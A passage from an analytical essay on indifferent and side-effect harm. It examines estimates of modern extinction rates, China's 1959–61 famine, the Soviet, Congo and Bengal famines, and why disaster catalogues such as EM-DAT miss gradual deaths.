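| 912 recorded, all groups | 163,000 assessed | 11 |
| 638 molluscs that specialists consider extinct | 80,000 described | 16 |
| 299 molluscs on the Red List | 6,559 assessed | 91 |
| 150,000 to 260,000 inferred, all groups | 2 million described | 150 to 260 |

Cowie's team calls the first assumption bold, and it is probably too bold. Many land snails live on a single island or limestone hill, where one introduced predator can kill them all. Butterflies can fly elsewhere, and assessors had listed only four of 973 as extinct, or about 8 E/MSY. About half of all described species are insects. If insects died out at the butterflies' rate and all other land and freshwater species at the snails' rate, roughly 50,000 to 80,000 species would have gone extinct. That estimate may still be too high, since plants seem to have fared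 better than snails, but it is more than 50 times the number of recorded extinctions.

### The dispute over a sixth mass extinction

Palaeontologists usually recognise five mass extinctions. The latest was 66 million years ago, when an asteroid struck and all dinosaurs except birds died out. Many biologists believe people have started a sixth. In 2023 Ceballos and Ehrlich argued that whole genera (groups of closely related species) of land vertebrates were disappearing at a rapidly accelerating rate, and that this threatened civilisation.

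In *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, Wiens and Saban (2025) repeated the count for all plants and animals. They found that 102 genera had been lost since 1500, or 0.45 percent of those with at least one assessed species. Birds and mammals accounted for 58 of them. Losses were highest in the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s, and have slowed since. Wiens and Saban point out that Ceballos and Ehrlich used the running total of lost genera, which can only go up. In a separate count of 912 extinct species, Wiens and Saban also found that extinctions had slowed over the past century among plants, arthropods and land vertebrates.

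Part of the slowdown could come from delays in the records, since assessors may wait decades before listing a missing species as extinct. Wiens and Saban checked this by adding 37 genera that are possibly extinct. Losses among those genera peaked in the 1960s, but including them did not change which decades were worst overall. For birds and mammals, which people watch closely, the slowdown looks real, and conservation is probably one reason. The evidence for arthropods is limited to 11 lost genera.

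Counting genera can also hide heavy losses of species. An amphibian genus contains 14.5 species on average and a bird genus 4.6, so many more amphibian species than bird species usually have to die out before a whole genus is gone. Only one amphibian genus is on the list, although the chytrid fungus helped wipe out dozens of amphibian species.

Ceballos told Science News, in *A sixth mass extinction?*, that the argument was about semantics. Ehrlich objected that it hardly matters whether an insect species still exists if only a small population is left. He is right that so small a population does little for an ecosystem, but population declines can't support his 2023 paper's claim that extinctions of genera were accelerating.

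Cowie's objection is harder to answer. Assessors had evaluated fewer than 2 percent of known invertebrate species by 2020, so recorded extinctions are mostly of animals that people study. Wiens and Saban reply that if unassessed insect genera died out as often as assessed ones, only about 139 more genera have gone extinct. They think even this number may be too high, because in 32 insect genera the only species assessed was an extinct one. They also concede that many distinct groups could have vanished before anyone described them. A larger random sample of insects would do more to settle this than further analysis of the Red List.

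The two sides also argued in the journal *Trends in Ecology and Evolution* in 2025. Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine warned that denying the possible start of a mass extinction would help bring one about, and Wiens and Saban replied under the title *Proponents of the Sixth Mass Extinction admit it is unsupported*. In 2022 Cowie and colleagues had already accepted that no mass extinction has happened yet if the term means losing 75 percent of species, but they maintained that one has probably begun. The two sides therefore disagree less about the present state of the world than their titles suggest.

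*A Sixth Mass Extinction?* (Linke and Clements, 2024) compares asking whether current losses amount to a mass extinction to asking how many grains of sand make a heap. The usual threshold, from Barnosky's team, is a loss of 75 percent of species within two million years. This must mean a net loss, because at 2 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY), ordinary turnover would remove 98 percent of today's species in that time while new ones replaced them. The threshold may be too strict. Marshall notes that if a recalculation by the palaeontologist Steven Stanley is right, only one of the five accepted mass extinctions reaches it, and the one caused by the asteroid impact falls short.

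### Islands in the past, continents now

About 20 percent of plant and animal species live only on islands, but 76 percent of the extinct genera did. Of the 32 extinct island bird genera, ten lived on the Mascarene Islands in the Indian Ocean, nine in Hawaii and seven in New Zealand. On continents, most extinctions were in fresh water, including those of all four extinct genera of ray-finned fish.

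Stolte reports that invasive species were the most frequent cause of extinction on islands and habitat loss the most important one on continents. Estimates of the share of extinctions caused by invasive species worldwide differ. Roy and colleagues attributed 60 percent of recorded extinctions at least partly to invasive species, but Hatfield, Allen and colleagues, in *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?*, cite an estimate of 25 percent for plants and 33 percent for animals. The estimates may differ because many extinctions have no recorded cause, and researchers can either count or exclude them.

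Saban and Wiens found no sign that climate change had increased extinctions over the past 200 years, but Hatfield and colleagues cite 41 species that it helped drive extinct. One was the Bramble Cay melomys, a rodent whose only known population lived on a small island that storms and erosion wore away. This harm was indifferent, because nobody who burned coal gained anything from the animal's death, and the people responsible were spread across the world.

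Most harm from invasive species and habitat loss is indifferent too, so side effects probably account for most recorded extinctions. But these extinctions have not risen in step with human resource use. In several groups they slowed during the twentieth century, even as people took much more of the world's plant growth. Island birds, for example, were in most danger when rats or cats first arrived, regardless of how much land people later farmed.

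Habitat loss may take longer to cause extinctions, because of extinction debt. Most threatened species live on continents and are losing their habitat. Saban and Wiens also found that past extinctions in a group of animals or plants were a weak guide to how threatened that group is today. The slowdown in extinctions is therefore poor evidence that extinction rates will be low over the next century.

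### Large mammals and the arrival of people

A count that starts in 1500 misses mammoths, ground sloths and most of the other large animals that people may have wiped out. Hatfield and colleagues start their count about 130,000 years ago. Of the 1,400 known mammal genera that have lived since then, 11 percent no longer exist in the wild. Among genera of animals heavier than 45 kilograms, the share is 43 percent.

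Andermann, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, counted 351 mammal species lost over roughly the same period and looked for times when the extinction rate jumped. The data fitted four jumps best:

| Jump in the extinction rate | What people were doing |
|---|---|
| 63,800 to 32,200 years ago | Spreading through Australia and Europe |
| 16,000 to 9,500 years ago | Spreading through the Americas |
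| 2,300 to 600 years ago | Settling many remote islands |
| 180 to 120 years ago | Industrialising, and expanding farms and trade |

The second jump also coincides with the end of the last ice age, and researchers still dispute how much of the loss was due to hunting, to burning and other changes to the land, and to the climate. Large mammals had survived earlier swings between cold and warm periods, which is a good reason to doubt that climate alone killed them. Ground sloths also survived in Cuba for thousands of years after they died out on the American mainland, although Cuba's climate had changed too.

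Hunters could have wiped out a slow-breeding species without killing many animals at a time. If a population can grow by at most 3 percent a year and hunters kill 5 percent, it shrinks by about 2 percent a year, and 100,000 animals are gone in under six centuries. The scarcity of sites where people killed these animals, which sceptics cite against the hunting explanation, therefore does not rule it out. People were probably the main cause in many places, and a changing climate may have made some populations easier to wipe out.

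Even if people caused most of these extinctions, many resulted from harm as a means, such as killing mammoths for meat, rather than indifferent harm. Predators that starved after people killed their prey suffered indifferent harm, as did grazers that lost their pasture to fires people set. Nobody can say how many species belong in each group.

Andermann and colleagues also calculated that mammals are now dying out about 1,700 times as fast as at the start of the period. For about 6,000 mammal species, that is a rise from roughly 0.03 E/MSY to 60 or 70. The same modern rate is only 30 to 35 times the background rate of 2 E/MSY that Ceballos used.

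### A fast loss that is still small

Wong Hearing and colleagues compared human effects on living things with 30 periods of great change in the fossil record. They concluded that people are causing the second-fastest loss in the Earth's history, after the asteroid impact. Marshall also ranks the current extinction rate as perhaps the second fastest. Hatfield and colleagues consider purely numerical comparisons of speed highly unreliable, and rank events mainly by the share of species or genera lost. They judge that human-caused extinctions have probably surpassed most other events since the asteroid, with the possible exception of one about 34 million years ago, when the climate cooled.

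An extinction rate depends on the period over which we average it. Suppose a volcanic crisis kills 5,000 of 10,000 species in 50,000 years, which is 10 E/MSY. If geologists can date the extinctions only to a span of seven million years, the average falls to 0.07 E/MSY, and the catastrophe looks like an ordinary period. Marshall thinks something like this happened with the end-Triassic extinction, about 201 million years ago. Its true rate was probably about 100 times the rate calculated from coarse dates.

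A modern rate of 11 E/MSY is thus about as fast as losing half of all species in 50,000 years, but it has lasted only 500 years and removed about half a percent of the assessed species. In Wong Hearing and colleagues' data, past short-lived disruptions lasted 800,000 years on average. If most of the extinctions in some of them came in brief bursts, those bursts could have been faster than human-driven extinction so far, so second place is uncertain.

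The fossil record and the modern one also cover different species. Palaeontologists identified the great extinctions mainly from sea animals with shells. In *A review of recent and future marine extinctions*, del Monte-Luna, Nakamura and colleagues (2023) found only 20 to 24 marine extinctions in the past 500 years, or about 0.03 E/MSY, which is below the usual background range. That rate is surely too low, because they divided by an estimated 1.8 million marine species, most of them undescribed. But so few recorded extinctions give little evidence of a mass extinction at sea. Many of the species that people have wiped out lived on islands where few animals fossilise. A future palaeontologist could miss between 66 and 98 percent of today's losses among four-limbed vertebrates, according to a study that Hatfield and colleagues cite.

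Whichever estimate is right, the total loss so far is far smaller than in the asteroid extinction. Cowie's highest figure is 13 percent of species, against an estimated 76 percent after the impact. At a constant rate of $r$ extinctions per species per year, losing 75 percent of species takes

$$t = \frac{\ln 4}{r}$$

years, if no new ones evolve. That is about 14,000 years at 100 E/MSY and 126,000 years at 11.

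The loss of 75 percent of species could come much sooner if the species now under threat die out quickly. Barnosky's team calculated that land vertebrates would reach that level in about 240 to 540 years if every threatened species disappeared within a century and losses then continued at that pace. If only the critically endangered species died out, over 500 years, it would take between 4,450 and 11,330 years. The Royal Society's *Past and future decline and extinction of species* also says that the extinction rate in the near future depends on how fast threatened species decline. However, once the threatened species were gone, the pace would continue only if some new danger started killing the others.

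Climate change could be that danger. Wiens told Science News that it could plausibly eliminate 30 or 40 percent of all species within a century, although he rejects the claim that a mass extinction is under way. Hatfield and colleagues cite an analysis of many published predictions whose estimates are lower, at 8.5 percent for 3°C of warming and 16 percent for 4.3°C.

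## China's famine of 1959 to 1961

Economic plans have killed people as well as wildlife. Between 1959 and 1961, China's government took so much grain from the countryside that tens of millions of villagers starved, more than in any other famine in history. The government wanted the grain to feed industrial workers and to trade abroad for machinery, and gained nothing from the deaths.

### Grain for factories

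In 1957 China was one of the poorest countries in the world, and about 80 percent of its people worked in farming. The next year Mao Zedong, who led the ruling Communist Party, launched the Great Leap Forward. According to the Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward*, he wanted to outproduce Britain and reach communism before the Soviet Union did.

The government had already merged family farms into collectives, and it now combined these into much larger communes. Villagers ate in communal kitchens. They could not legally keep grain at home, trade it or move away, so when a commune's store ran out they had almost no other way to get food. In *China's Great Leap Forward or Backward*, An, Li and Yang trace the disaster to unrealistic hopes that collective farming would raise harvests. Expecting plenty of food, planners moved workers from farming into steelmaking and other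 industry, and demanded more grain from those who stayed.

*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) shows that local officials competed to report enormous harvests, which was what Mao hoped to hear. The real harvest fell by about 15 percent per person in 1959, yet the state took more grain than ever. In *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, a review of a collection of archival documents, Bernstein (2013) puts the state's share that season at 39.7 percent of the crop, or 28 percent after it sold some back to villages. Grain exports roughly doubled to 4.1 million tonnes a year. China exported 9.6 million tonnes during the Great Leap, enough to give about 17 million people a full diet for three years.

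Officials who reported hunger risked punishment. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap at a meeting in Lushan in July 1959, Mao purged him and began a campaign against "Rightists". In one county in Guizhou province, the party secretary ordered the police to withhold 100 letters. In one of them, a local official wrote to Mao about inflated harvest figures and mass starvation, and the authorities punished the official with hard labour. Officials who could not meet their quotas often insisted that villagers were hiding grain and had people beaten to find it.

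### Counting the dead

Demographers cannot simply add up the deaths that officials recorded. Garnaut (2014), in *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine*, reports that official figures missed more than a third of the deaths and a fifth of the births between the censuses of 1953 and 1964. Demographers therefore work mainly from the censuses and from later surveys that asked women about the children they had borne. In simplified form, the number of excess deaths is

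$$E = (P_{1953} + B - P_{1964}) - N$$

where $P$ is the population in each census, $B$ is the number of births in between, and $N$ is the number of people who would have died without a famine. The part in brackets gives all deaths, if few people entered or left the country.

The estimated death toll depends heavily on the choice of $N$. China had about 650 million people, so raising the assumed normal death rate from 10 to 15 per thousand lowers the estimate by 13 million over four years.

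| Estimate by | Excess deaths, millions |
|---|---|
| Jiang Zhenghua | 17 |
| Li Chengrui | 22 |
| Ansley Coale; Judith Banister | 27 |
| Gérard Calot | 28 |
| Basil Ashton and colleagues | 29.5 |
| Cao Shuji | 32.5 |
| Yang Jisheng | 36 |
| Frank Dikötter | at least 45 |

Dikötter, a historian who worked in Chinese party archives, gave his figure in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* (International Herald Tribune, 2010). In *Great Leap into Famine* (2011), Ó Gráda objects that Dikötter raised Cao's estimate by about half because some archives reported more deaths than the local histories Cao had used. Dikötter also assumed a normal death rate of 10 per thousand. The rate was probably about 25 soon after the 1949 revolution, and Ó Gráda doubts it could have fallen so far in under a decade. The official rate for 1957 was 10.8, but if the records missed a third of deaths that year, the true rate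 was about 16.

Dikötter's own evidence from Sichuan province shows the difficulty. In 1962 the province's head of public security reported 10.6 million deaths over four years. Sichuan had roughly 70 million people. If his figure included deaths from all causes, about 2.8 million of them would have happened anyway at a normal annual death rate of 10 per thousand, or about 4.5 million at a rate of 16.

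At the other extreme, the mathematician Sun Jingxian puts the toll at only 3.66 million, according to ChinaFile's *Who Killed More*. Sun argues that most of the missing people had moved and dropped out of the household registers. Garnaut replies that this ignores the censuses and the fertility surveys. Even one of Sun's allies noticed that the 1964 census counted fewer people over 65 than the 1953 census, which migration within China cannot explain. A toll of around 30 million seems most likely, since Cao's estimate from local histories nearly matches most estimates from censuses.

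### Why fertile regions starved

In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) compared harvests, procurement and deaths in 19 provinces. They calculated that the countryside kept enough of the 1959 harvest to give each villager 2,329 calories a day. They estimated that people needed an average of 1,871 for heavy farm work and healthy growth in children, and 804 to stay alive. If these figures are roughly right, villagers starved because some places had far less food than others. Ó Gráda cautions that the official harvest figures may be inflated and may include husks, which would make the surplus smaller.

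Meng and colleagues also found that during the famine, provinces that grew more grain per person had higher death rates. A province that grew twice as much per person had about 10 percent more deaths. There was no clear link in other years. Inflated harvest reports could have produced this result, so they estimated each harvest from the weather, the land and the rural population. They then checked 511 counties using the 1990 census and found that unusually few of the children born during the famine had survived in counties with good natural conditions for grain.

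Sichuan is missing from their sample, although its official death rate in 1960 was more than twice the national average. Ó Gráda found that the famine was worst in the poorest regions. His finding and theirs could both be true, because a province can grow plenty of grain per person and still be poor if it has little industry.

To explain the pattern, Meng and colleagues looked at how the state set its quotas. Planners forecast each region's harvest, subtracted what they thought the villagers needed, and claimed the rest. Officials often took more than a year to verify a harvest, so the forecasts relied on figures at least two years old. If $\hat{P}$ is the forecast harvest per person, $P$ is the actual harvest and $c$ is the planned ration, the quota is $\hat{P} - c$ and the villagers keep

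$$P - (\hat{P} - c) = c - (\hat{P} - P)$$

so any shortfall from the forecast comes entirely out of their food.

Suppose two villages have 1,000 people each. The planners intend to leave each village 220 tonnes of grain, and people begin to starve if a village has less than 150. Then both harvests come in 20 percent below the forecast:

| Tonnes of grain | Fertile village | Poor village |
|---|---|---|
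| Forecast harvest | 400 | 250 |
| Fixed quota | 180 | 30 |
| Actual harvest | 320 | 200 |
| Left for villagers | 140 | 170 |

People starve in the fertile village because it lost 80 tonnes and the poor one lost only 50. The two villages still have 310 tonnes between them, enough to keep everyone above the starvation level if they could share it. A state that adjusted its quotas after the harvest could have left each village its full 220 tonnes, but it would then have collected only 80 tonnes for the cities instead of 210.

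This example assumes that everyone reported the harvest honestly. If exaggerated reports had raised both forecasts by 10 percent, the villages would have kept only 100 and 145 tonnes, and both would have starved. Inflated reports probably made the famine much worse, but old figures and fixed quotas were dangerous even without exaggeration.

The planners had some reason to keep the quotas fixed. If a village could lower its quota by reporting a bad harvest, every village would have an incentive to report one. The government was also short of people who could check harvest reports. A purge in 1957 had removed many of its statisticians, and reaching a remote commune could take weeks.

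Meng and colleagues estimate, in what they call a crude calculation, that the inflexible quotas account for 32 to 43 percent of the famine's deaths. By that estimate, more than half of the deaths had other causes, such as the zeal of particular leaders.

### What Mao knew

Dikötter argues that Mao received many reports of the famine and pressed for more grain. Dikötter's best-known evidence is the record of a secret meeting in Shanghai in March 1959, at which Mao told officials to take up to a third of the grain. He also said that when food was short it was "better to let half the people die" so that the other half could eat.

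Bernstein reads the remark as hyperbole, since Mao spoke just as casually about losing half the population in a nuclear war. Shortly after the meeting, Mao was worrying about 25.2 million people at risk of starvation. Some historians think he was talking about cutting the number of industrial projects, and his previous sentence was indeed about spreading resources too evenly. But some people took the words literally. Soon afterwards, a poster in Shandong province accused Mao of ordering half the population to starve.

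Historians who stress ignorance can point to how slowly news reached Beijing. Liu Shaoqi, one of the most senior leaders, grasped the scale of the famine only when he visited his home village in 1961. Mao was visibly shaken in October 1960 when he received a report that hunger and violence had killed 1.05 million people in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan province. Ó Gráda blames Mao for the policies, but maintains that "reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance" differ from knowingly starving millions. Bramall (2011), in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, rejects the view that responsibility lies squarely with Mao and the party leadership, although he accepts that their zeal contributed significantly to the deaths.

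Bernstein's *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006) takes an intermediate position that fits the evidence best. In late 1958 Mao himself condemned officials for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food, and recognised that pressure from campaigns against Rightists was a major cause. After the Lushan meeting he revived the same policies and started a harsher campaign. He may not have known how many people were dying in early 1960, but he had good reason to expect deaths, and he had frightened the people who could have told him. Most of this harm came from disregard, because Mao could have learned about the famine by asking, unlike the frog traders of the 1970s, who could not have learned about the chytrid fungus that way.

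### Farmers the state needed

The state's plan depended on farmers to grow the grain it took. Under the sorting test, the harm to people whom the communes worked and underfed was therefore harm as a means, as in other forced labour. Old people and young children died at the highest rates. Their deaths were closer to indifferent harm, because they grew little grain and the plan would have gone at least as well without them, but no step in it was meant to kill them.

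Some of the harm was targeted. Dikötter reports that officials withheld food from people too sick to work, and estimates that they tortured to death or executed 2 to 3 million people. Ó Gráda considers Dikötter's figures for violent deaths weakly supported guesses but finds the evidence of terror compelling.

The famine also damaged the plan. In the provinces that Meng and colleagues studied, the harvest fell from 123 million tonnes in 1959 to 106 million in 1960, partly because farmers were too weak to work properly and had eaten their seed. The government depended on farmers for grain, so it could not keep starving them without running out itself. It also had to fear rebellion, and at the Shanghai meeting Mao said that "peasants will not rebel" as long as the state took no more than a third of the grain.

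In the summer of 1960 the government began sending recently recruited factory workers back to their villages. It let families cook at home and grow sweet potatoes for themselves again, and sometimes ignored black-market trade in food. After the Xinyang report, Mao blamed local officials and ordered investigations. The famine ended in 1961, when the government sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, used up 30 million tonnes of reserves and began importing more grain than it exported. By 1965 the state was taking about 10 percent of the harvest, down from a peak of almost 30.

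The government's dependence on its farmers thus limited the harm, but slowly, and a large share of the victims had already died by the summer of 1960. It gave the least protection to people who could not work, since the quotas were meant to leave rural workers enough food to stay productive. City workers, whom industry needed, fared much better than villagers. In Anhui province, the urban death rate rose by 260 percent, while the rural rate rose almost eightfold.

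### The Soviet famine of 1932 to 1933

Soviet leaders also took grain from collective farms to pay for industry, and up to 6.5 million people died in the famine that followed. In 2015 Meng and colleagues suggested that rigid quotas might explain the Soviet famine as well as China's, since the Soviet death rate seemed higher in the more productive regions.

One of them, Nancy Qian, later helped assemble better data, which do not support that suggestion. Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024), in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, found that death rates in 1933 were unrelated to how much food a region produced but rose with the share of ethnic Ukrainians in its population, even outside Ukraine. Ukraine had grown enough food in 1932 to avoid a famine, but the state planned to take more grain from areas with more Ukrainians, and did so. Restrictions on leaving the affected areas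 raised the death toll.

This is strong evidence of bias against Ukrainians, but historians still dispute whether Stalin's government wanted them dead. It might have starved them to break their resistance to Soviet rule, which would be targeted harm, or it might have taken more grain wherever that was easier. Broadstreet's *Stalin's Famine* reports that within Ukraine, districts with more collective farming had higher death rates than otherwise similar districts, and that officials could take grain more easily from collectivised areas. But ease of collection doesn't easily explain the planned quotas, because the state had set higher ones for Ukrainian areas before anyone collected the grain.

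## Forced rubber in the Congo and wartime grain in Bengal

China's government needed farmers, and this eventually limited how many people it starved. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, as his personal colony from 1885 to 1908. The rubber companies there also needed local people, but this did little to protect them. In Bengal in 1943, the British authorities had little use for most of the people who starved. Both the Congo and Bengal disasters eased partly because outsiders with the power to act learned of them.

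### Four kilograms a fortnight

The Free State was nearly bankrupt until the 1890s, when inflatable tyres created a boom in demand for rubber. Rubber vines grew wild in its forests. Leopold declared all vacant land and whatever grew on it state property, and granted large areas, called concessions, to private companies. The two largest rubber companies, Abir and Anversoise, operated in the north from 1892 to 1906, and Leopold held a majority stake in both.

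Lowes and Montero describe how the companies got their rubber in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*. European agents counted the men in each village and taxed each one about 4 kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks. As the nearby vines gave out, men in one area had to spend about 10 days in every 14 in the forest. Guards whipped, imprisoned or killed men who fell short, or held their families hostage until they delivered. In July 1902, agents were holding 44 chiefs from the villages around one post.

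The companies mostly recruited guards from other parts of the Congo, because outsiders were more willing to use violence against the villagers. Officers demanded a human hand for every bullet used, to stop soldiers from wasting ammunition. Soldiers who had used a bullet on game sometimes cut a hand from a living person to account for it. Leopold reportedly called cutting off hands idiotic, because workers' hands were the one thing he needed in the Congo.

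Roes (2010), in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo*, warns against explaining all of this by the king's greed. The state had little money and few officials, so it let agents collect what they could, using methods partly copied from slave raiders in the east. The more agents collected, the more they earned. A decree of 1903 limited forced labour to 40 hours a month, but the administration in Brussels made clear that revenue should keep rising.

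### How many people the Congo lost

Disease and hunger probably killed far more people than violence did. Men who were away gathering rubber could not clear new fields, guards took livestock, and soldiers burned the crops of villages that repeatedly missed their quotas. Hungry people were more likely to die of sleeping sickness and smallpox, which spread along the state's transport routes. Others fled, and fewer children were born.

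Nobody knows the total loss, because the first census came only in 1924. It put the population at about 10 million. If a share $d$ of the original population had disappeared by then, the loss was

$$L = 10 \text{ million} \times \frac{d}{1-d}$$

A Belgian commission suggested in 1919 that the Congo's population had fallen by half. With about 10 million people remaining, that implies a loss of 10 million, the figure Adam Hochschild made famous in *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998). A fall of only a fifth would imply a loss of 2.5 million. The evidence for a half came largely from the rubber districts, and the historian Jan Vansina, whose work Hochschild had cited, later concluded that it could not be extended to the whole country.

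In *La démographie du Congo sous la colonisation belge*, Sanderson instead projected the population backwards from 1955, using its mix of ages and sexes to estimate death rates. In 2020 he concluded that a loss of 1 to 5 million was possible, with the low end most plausible. Guido Gryseels, director of Belgium's Africa museum, told China Daily that 1 to 2 million people had died. Projecting back 70 years requires guesses about decades with almost no records, but a loss of a few million or less seems more likely than 10 million.

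A population can also shrink because fewer children are born, so its decline can't be read as a death toll. Romaniuk (2013), in *La démographie de la RD du Congo sous le régime du colonialisme*, attributes the decline mainly to venereal disease, which left many women infertile. In the worst-affected regions, nearly half of all women never had a live birth. If 40 people in every thousand die each year, which is close to his estimate of the normal rate, and births fall to 30, the population shrinks by 1 percent a year and loses a third of its people in 40 years with no increase in the death rate.

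Romaniuk bases this on a national survey he directed in the 1950s, which is good evidence about births but weak evidence about deaths around 1900. He blames slave traders for bringing the diseases, but soldiers who took women in one district after another probably spread them further. Roes notes that the population also fell sharply in some areas that the major epidemics never reached.

### Effects a century later

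Lowes and Montero also compared people living just inside and just outside the former Abir and Anversoise concessions. Europeans had barely explored the interior in 1892, so they drew the concessions' borders along river basins, and villages on either side had probably been much alike before then. In surveys from 2007 and 2014, people just inside had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling and were about a quarter less wealthy than people just outside.

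The schooling estimate has a standard error of about 0.64 years, so the true gap could plausibly be from two months to more than two and a half years. Part of the gap may also exist because more capable people moved out of the concessions, but Lowes and Montero calculate that such migration would have had to be very common to explain all of it.

One cause of the later poverty in the former concessions may be that the companies replaced chiefs who resisted them. Chiefs there are still less likely to have been elected, and they do less to maintain roads and schools. The companies gained nothing from this poverty, so it was indifferent harm.

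### Workers with little time left to be useful

The companies could not get rubber without the gatherers. Under the sorting test, forcing the gatherers to work and taking their families hostage were therefore harm as a means. Killing people who rebelled was targeted harm. The deaths from sleeping sickness and the loss of births were side effects, and they left the companies with fewer workers.

The companies had little reason to preserve their workforce because the rubber was running out. Suppose a company can take 50 kilograms a year from a man for 20 years, or 100 kilograms a year for five years before he dies or flees. The gentler plan yields twice as much rubber if the vines last 20 years, but half as much if they last only five. By 1905 the vines in the upper Congo basin were nearly exhausted, and plantations in Asia would soon bring down the price. An agent paid according to the current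 year's rubber had even less reason than the company to plan for the next decade.

### Rice and boats in wartime Bengal

Japan conquered Burma in early 1942. This cut off Burmese rice and brought the Japanese army close to Bengal, then a province of British India with about 60 million people. To deny transport and food to an invader, officials seized or destroyed more than 40,000 boats along the coast and bought up rice they considered surplus. Many fishermen could no longer work, and traders could not move food by water. In October a cyclone struck, and a fungal disease damaged the main winter rice crop. Other provinces restricted grain sales to Bengal.

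Meanwhile, the government was printing money to pay for the war. The army and large employers in Calcutta bought rice at almost any price to feed soldiers and industrial workers. The price of a maund of rice (about 37 kilograms) in Calcutta rose from 13 or 14 rupees in December 1942 to more than 30 by the following May, while farm labourers' wages rose much less.

The provincial government never formally declared a famine, which would have obliged it to provide relief. India's government asked London for 500,000 tons of grain, but the war cabinet prioritized other uses of its ships and offered much less. Most estimates put the death toll at 2 to 3 million. The Business Standard's *The politically induced famine of Bengal in 1943* gives at least 3 million, while the official inquiry of 1945 estimated about 1.5 million. Many victims died of malaria, cholera or smallpox.

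Bengal is a purer case of indifferent harm than the Congo, because defending the coast required removing boats and would have worked just as well if no fishermen had lived there. Some historians attribute the delay in sending grain to Winston Churchill's contempt for Indians. Contempt may well have made ministers more willing to disregard the deaths, but it doesn't show that they wanted people to die.

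### Whether Bengal ran short of rice

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people starved in Bengal in 1943 because they lost the ability to buy food, even though the province still had enough. He used the term "entitlement" for the food a person can obtain through work, trade, property or public support. By his figures, the rice supply in 1943 was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 percent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine.

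Suppose 100 people spend all their wages on the 1,500 kilograms of rice available each month. Each person's share of the rice then equals their share of total wages. The table shows what happens if half of them find war work at triple the pay, and what happens if the harvest also falls by a tenth.

| Kilograms of rice a month | War worker | Farm labourer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wages, normal harvest | 15 | 15 |
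| Equal wages, harvest down 10% | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| War pay tripled, normal harvest | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| War pay tripled, harvest down 10% | 20.25 | 6.75 |

The change in wages harms the labourers far more than the poor harvest does. With equal wages, the harvest would have to fall by half to leave them with 7.5 kilograms. The example exaggerates the effect, since better-paid workers would not buy that much more rice to eat. Many households and traders in Bengal did hoard rice, however.

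Critics think the shortage was much worse than Sen supposed. Peter Bowbrick argued that Sen had relied on poor harvest statistics, and Mark Tauger stressed the fungal disease, which had cut the yields of some rice varieties at research stations by more than half. When officials searched Bengal for hoarded rice in June 1943, they found few large stocks, which also suggests a real shortage. Officials who believed there was enough rice spent months blaming hoarders when they should have been importing grain. Ó Gráda's view seems the most reasonable. He argues that rice was short, but that the government could have prevented mass starvation if it had given people in Bengal a higher priority during the war.

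*Drought and Famine in India, 1870-2016* (2019) seems at first to support Sen. It uses soil moisture reconstructed from weather records and simulations to link five of India's six major famines in the period to drought. The exception was the 1943 famine, which the lead author, Vimal Mishra, blamed on "a complete policy failure", according to Al Jazeera's *Churchill’s policies to blame for 1943 Bengal famine* (2019). The article also reports that rainfall in the region was above normal from June to September 1943.

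But the main crop that failed was harvested around the end of 1942, so rain in the summer of 1943 came too late to affect it. That rain watered the next crop, which helped end the famine. A cyclone or a fungus can also ruin rice even when the soil is wet. The study is good evidence against drought as the cause, but it does not settle whether Bengal was short of rice.

### How outsiders intervened

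The first European protests against the Free State came largely from traders whom Leopold's monopolies had shut out. Missionaries then reported the violence. E. D. Morel, a shipping clerk, noticed that ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and went back carrying mainly guns and ammunition, and concluded that the rubber came from forced labour. After 1900 he led an international campaign. Roger Casement, a British consul, travelled through the Congo in 1903 and confirmed many of the accusations in his report, as did Leopold's own commission of inquiry in 1905. Belgium annexed the Congo in 1908.

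Bevernage (2018) describes accounts that treat the commission's report as a direct cause of the Free State's fall. Roes gives international pressure much of the credit for the annexation, but finds little evidence that conditions changed abruptly in 1908. In some areas the rubber system had already collapsed because vines and people were scarce and the survivors resisted. Elsewhere, forced collection continued after the annexation. The campaign probably prevented some harm, but much had already been done.

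Relief came much faster in Bengal. In August 1943 *The Statesman*, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, published photographs of people starving in the streets. In October Archibald Wavell became viceroy, the head of British government in India. Within days he visited Calcutta and ordered the army to help distribute food. Grain came in from other provinces and from abroad, and a very good harvest followed in December, but disease kept the death rate high well into 1944.

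Wavell could act faster partly because he already had authority over Bengal, and soldiers and trucks there. No one had such authority over Leopold, so Morel's campaign had to persuade voters and governments in other countries. In both cases, though, the people being harmed could do little to make their rulers stop.

Sen later argued that famines don't happen in democracies with a free press, because governments there fear newspapers and voters. The soil moisture study fits this. It found three major droughts after India's independence in 1947, and none led to a famine. Better irrigation, higher yields and larger grain reserves probably helped too.

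Outside pressure also depends on which harms outsiders see. The Congo campaigners showed audiences photographs of people whose hands soldiers had cut off, and Roes argues that this focus on mutilation kept starvation and other harms out of view.

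## Why lists of disasters miss gradual harm

Most lists of disasters and wars are event catalogues, datasets that record harm as separate events with a date, a place and a minimum size. They work well for earthquakes and battles, but they leave out most deaths that build up over years from hunger, disease or pollution. Indifferent harm often causes deaths of this kind.

### What qualifies as an event

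EM-DAT (2023), the best-known disaster catalogue, contains more than 27,000 records of floods, earthquakes, accidents and other disasters since 1900. Under its *Entry Criteria*, a disaster must kill at least ten people, affect at least 100, or lead to an emergency declaration or a call for international help. Each entry also needs two sources, a year, a country and a type of disaster, but the entry for a slow disaster such as a drought doesn't need a month or day. Wars and terrorist attacks do not count.

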